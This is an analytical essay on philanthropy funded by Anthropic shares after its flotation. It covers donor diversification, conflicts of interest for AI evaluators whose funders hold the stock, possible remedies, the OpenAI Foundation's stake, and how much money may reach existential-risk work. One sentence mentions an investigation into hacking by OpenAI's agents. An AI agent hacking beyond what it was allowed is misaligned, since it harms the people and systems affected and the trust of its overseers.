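This works only if AI has stalled. Anthropic's shares could also fall by 80% because a competitor overtook it, customers found cheaper models, or investors got tired of paying for computing power. In any of these cases, AI would be about as dangerous as before, or more dangerous if the new leader cared less about safety, and the field would have lost most of its expected income. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. The collapse in crypto prices in 2022 likewise did not make AI safer.

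The money would still be useful even if AI progress did stall. Research that takes ten years becomes more useful if there are ten years left, but only if somebody keeps paying the researchers. A stall also wouldn't reduce the need for work on pandemics or nuclear war, and organisations working on those could lose the same donors.

The same reasoning gives donors who hold Anthropic shares a reason to sell some of them. If Anthropic does very well, a donor who kept everything in its shares will be rich, but the field will already have plenty of money and an extra dollar will achieve relatively little. If Anthropic does badly while AI keeps advancing, that donor will be poor when money is scarce and each dollar would achieve a lot. But selling can mean missing later gains. A donor who sold at $83 had missed a 45% gain two weeks later.

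### Evaluators whose funders own the shares

On X, Bass (2026), a hostile critic, made the bluntest accusation of a conflict of interest. His main target was METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, including Anthropic's. He said METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", arguing that it depends on organisations funded by Good Ventures and that most of Good Ventures' portfolio is Anthropic stock. He valued the stock at more than $7.7 billion, which Good Ventures has not confirmed. He added that the same money pays for journalism that warns about AI, so the warnings increase as Anthropic grows.

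That last claim goes too far, because an investor who sells shares and donates the proceeds is spending their own money, and Anthropic can't stop the donations. But a funder other than Anthropic can still have an interest in Anthropic's success.

Suppose a foundation holds $5 billion of Anthropic shares and spends 5% of their value a year, including $10 million on an evaluator. The evaluator publishes a damning report about Anthropic, and the shares fall by 10%. The foundation loses $500 million and cuts its yearly budget by $25 million. If it spreads the cut evenly, the evaluator loses $1 million a year. Hiding the findings to avoid that loss would risk the evaluator's reputation, which is the main thing it has to offer. The greater pressure would come from the foundation's much larger loss, if the foundation held the report against the evaluator or the evaluator feared that it would.

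People can feel that fear even when nobody has threatened them. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant reported that outsiders say the movement has an incentive to "suck up to any group that are about to become rich", and he had no solid answer to this. He had talked to Bankman-Fried, and even after FTX failed he felt reluctant to insult him in case Bankman-Fried became powerful again.

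Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the donors themselves, arguing that effective altruism lets technology executives believe they know better than everyone else where their wealth should go. He also points to personal ties between Anthropic and other funders of its likely grantees. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Open Philanthropy, and selling shares does not remove that kind of tie.

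The account of motives is a weak point in Bass's theory. Warnings about AI might help Anthropic by making it look like the responsible choice, and regulation might burden its smaller competitors. But warnings can also lead governments to restrict what Anthropic sells. Moskovitz has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too quickly for society to control, which would be an odd thing to say if he wanted to protect his investment.

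A biased funder could also be too hard on Anthropic's rivals. Redwood Research helped to investigate the hacking by OpenAI's agents, and someone at OpenAI could complain that Redwood's main funder has links to investors in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that these links affected Redwood's work, but a critical report about OpenAI would be more convincing from an organisation without them.

### What would reduce the conflict

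The donor or the charity can sell the shares promptly, although the lock-up delays this until 2027 for many donors. Once the charity has the cash, a fall in Anthropic's price can't shrink that gift. The donor still has an interest in the price, since a co-founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion keeps $4 billion in the company. The charity may have one too, if it hopes for another gift the next year.

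Donors who move their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, no longer profit personally when the share price rises. But the nonprofit's budget still depends on that price, so an evaluator that relies on the nonprofit for funding also has a financial interest in it. To remove that conflict of interest, the nonprofit would have to sell the shares.

Donors could pay into a blind fund, in which independent managers choose the grants and recipients don't learn whose money they have. This would make it much harder for recipients to flatter donors or for donors to punish recipients. It would work less well if nearly all the donors came from Anthropic, since recipients could guess the source. Anonymity would also make it harder for outsiders to find conflicts of interest, which is already a problem with donor-advised funds.

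Recusal means that people with a conflict of interest stay out of the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its recommenders vote on declared conflicts, and Coefficient Giving bans its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. An evaluator could keep anyone who owns Anthropic shares, or lives with someone who does, away from its work on Anthropic. Such rules work much better for staff than for donors, because an organisation can't ask its main funder to step aside from the decision to fund it.

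The Future of Life Institute refuses money from Anthropic and its competitors, and the Horizon Institute refuses money from all companies. These rules may not cover gifts from a company's employees or from investors such as Tallinn, and much of the new money will come from those gifts.

Refusing all Anthropic-linked money would be a much stricter policy, and few evaluators could afford it while Coefficient Giving directs most of the field's funding. The Future of Life Institute can be selective because Vitalik Buterin's gift still funds it. An evaluator might more realistically refuse such money for work on Anthropic and its direct competitors, publish every large donor's known stake in an AI company, and keep enough cash in reserve to operate for a year after losing any one of these donors.

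### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls Anthropic's main rival, also has a large pool of charitable shares, about 26% of OpenAI. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* valued the stake at about $130 billion, and at the valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round it would be worth about $220 billion. OpenAI's shares were still private when Anthropic listed, so they would have been harder to sell.

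The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, whereas Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a company that belongs to Anthropic. The foundation is also a nonprofit, so it can't return the money to shareholders. But it is supposed to hold OpenAI to its mission, which can conflict with its financial interest because its wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI's value. If it decided that a profitable model was too dangerous to release, it would reduce its own endowment.

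*Frontier Lab Cost Structure* argues that the foundation is unlikely to spend much on safety, because its board members have strong incentives to preserve its capital. This is an outsider's interpretation of their motives and doesn't establish what they plan to do. A charity that wanted to rely less on Anthropic's donors could still apply to the foundation for a grant, but that would help only if Anthropic alone got into trouble, not if AI shares crashed.

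### How much will reach existential-risk work

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. According to Stan, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a similar figure of roughly $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares. Both estimates cover giving to all causes, including malaria and art museums.

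Chen's page, *About me and Manifund*, puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2025 at $100 million to $500 million. Even a small part of $37 billion would be large by comparison.

| Share going to existential-risk work | Amount a year | Compared with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 million | 0.7 times |
| 5% | $1.85 billion | 3.7 times |
| 20% | $7.4 billion | 15 times |

It is unclear what share of Anthropic employees' donations will go to existential-risk organisations. Some employees have suggested that they will give to organisations connected with effective altruism, according to Shultz, but that movement also supports global health and animal welfare. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing influenced many of these donors, called the flotation a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that at least one co-founder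 plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. Employees who think Anthropic's own research is the best way to make AI safe may prefer to donate to other causes.

The timing is also uncertain, because money can sit in a donor-advised fund for years. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, still expects younger donors to give quickly. Shultz cites a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they discussed the flotation, they talked most often about where to donate.

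Existing funders are preparing for the expected money. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations, on the theory that no one is working on some critical problems. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its spending rapidly, partly as a bet that new donors will arrive. If they don't, it will have to support several much larger organisations by itself.

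Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warned in AsiaOne that spending philanthropic money well is hard and "not an automatic step". Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grantmaking in AI safety. If 5% of the $37 billion went to that field and 45 people distributed it, each would have to give away about $41 million a year. At the average size of Manifund's recent regrants, each would have to make almost 3,000 grants a year. Making a few very large grants to organisations they already know would be much easier, but it would not help newcomers.
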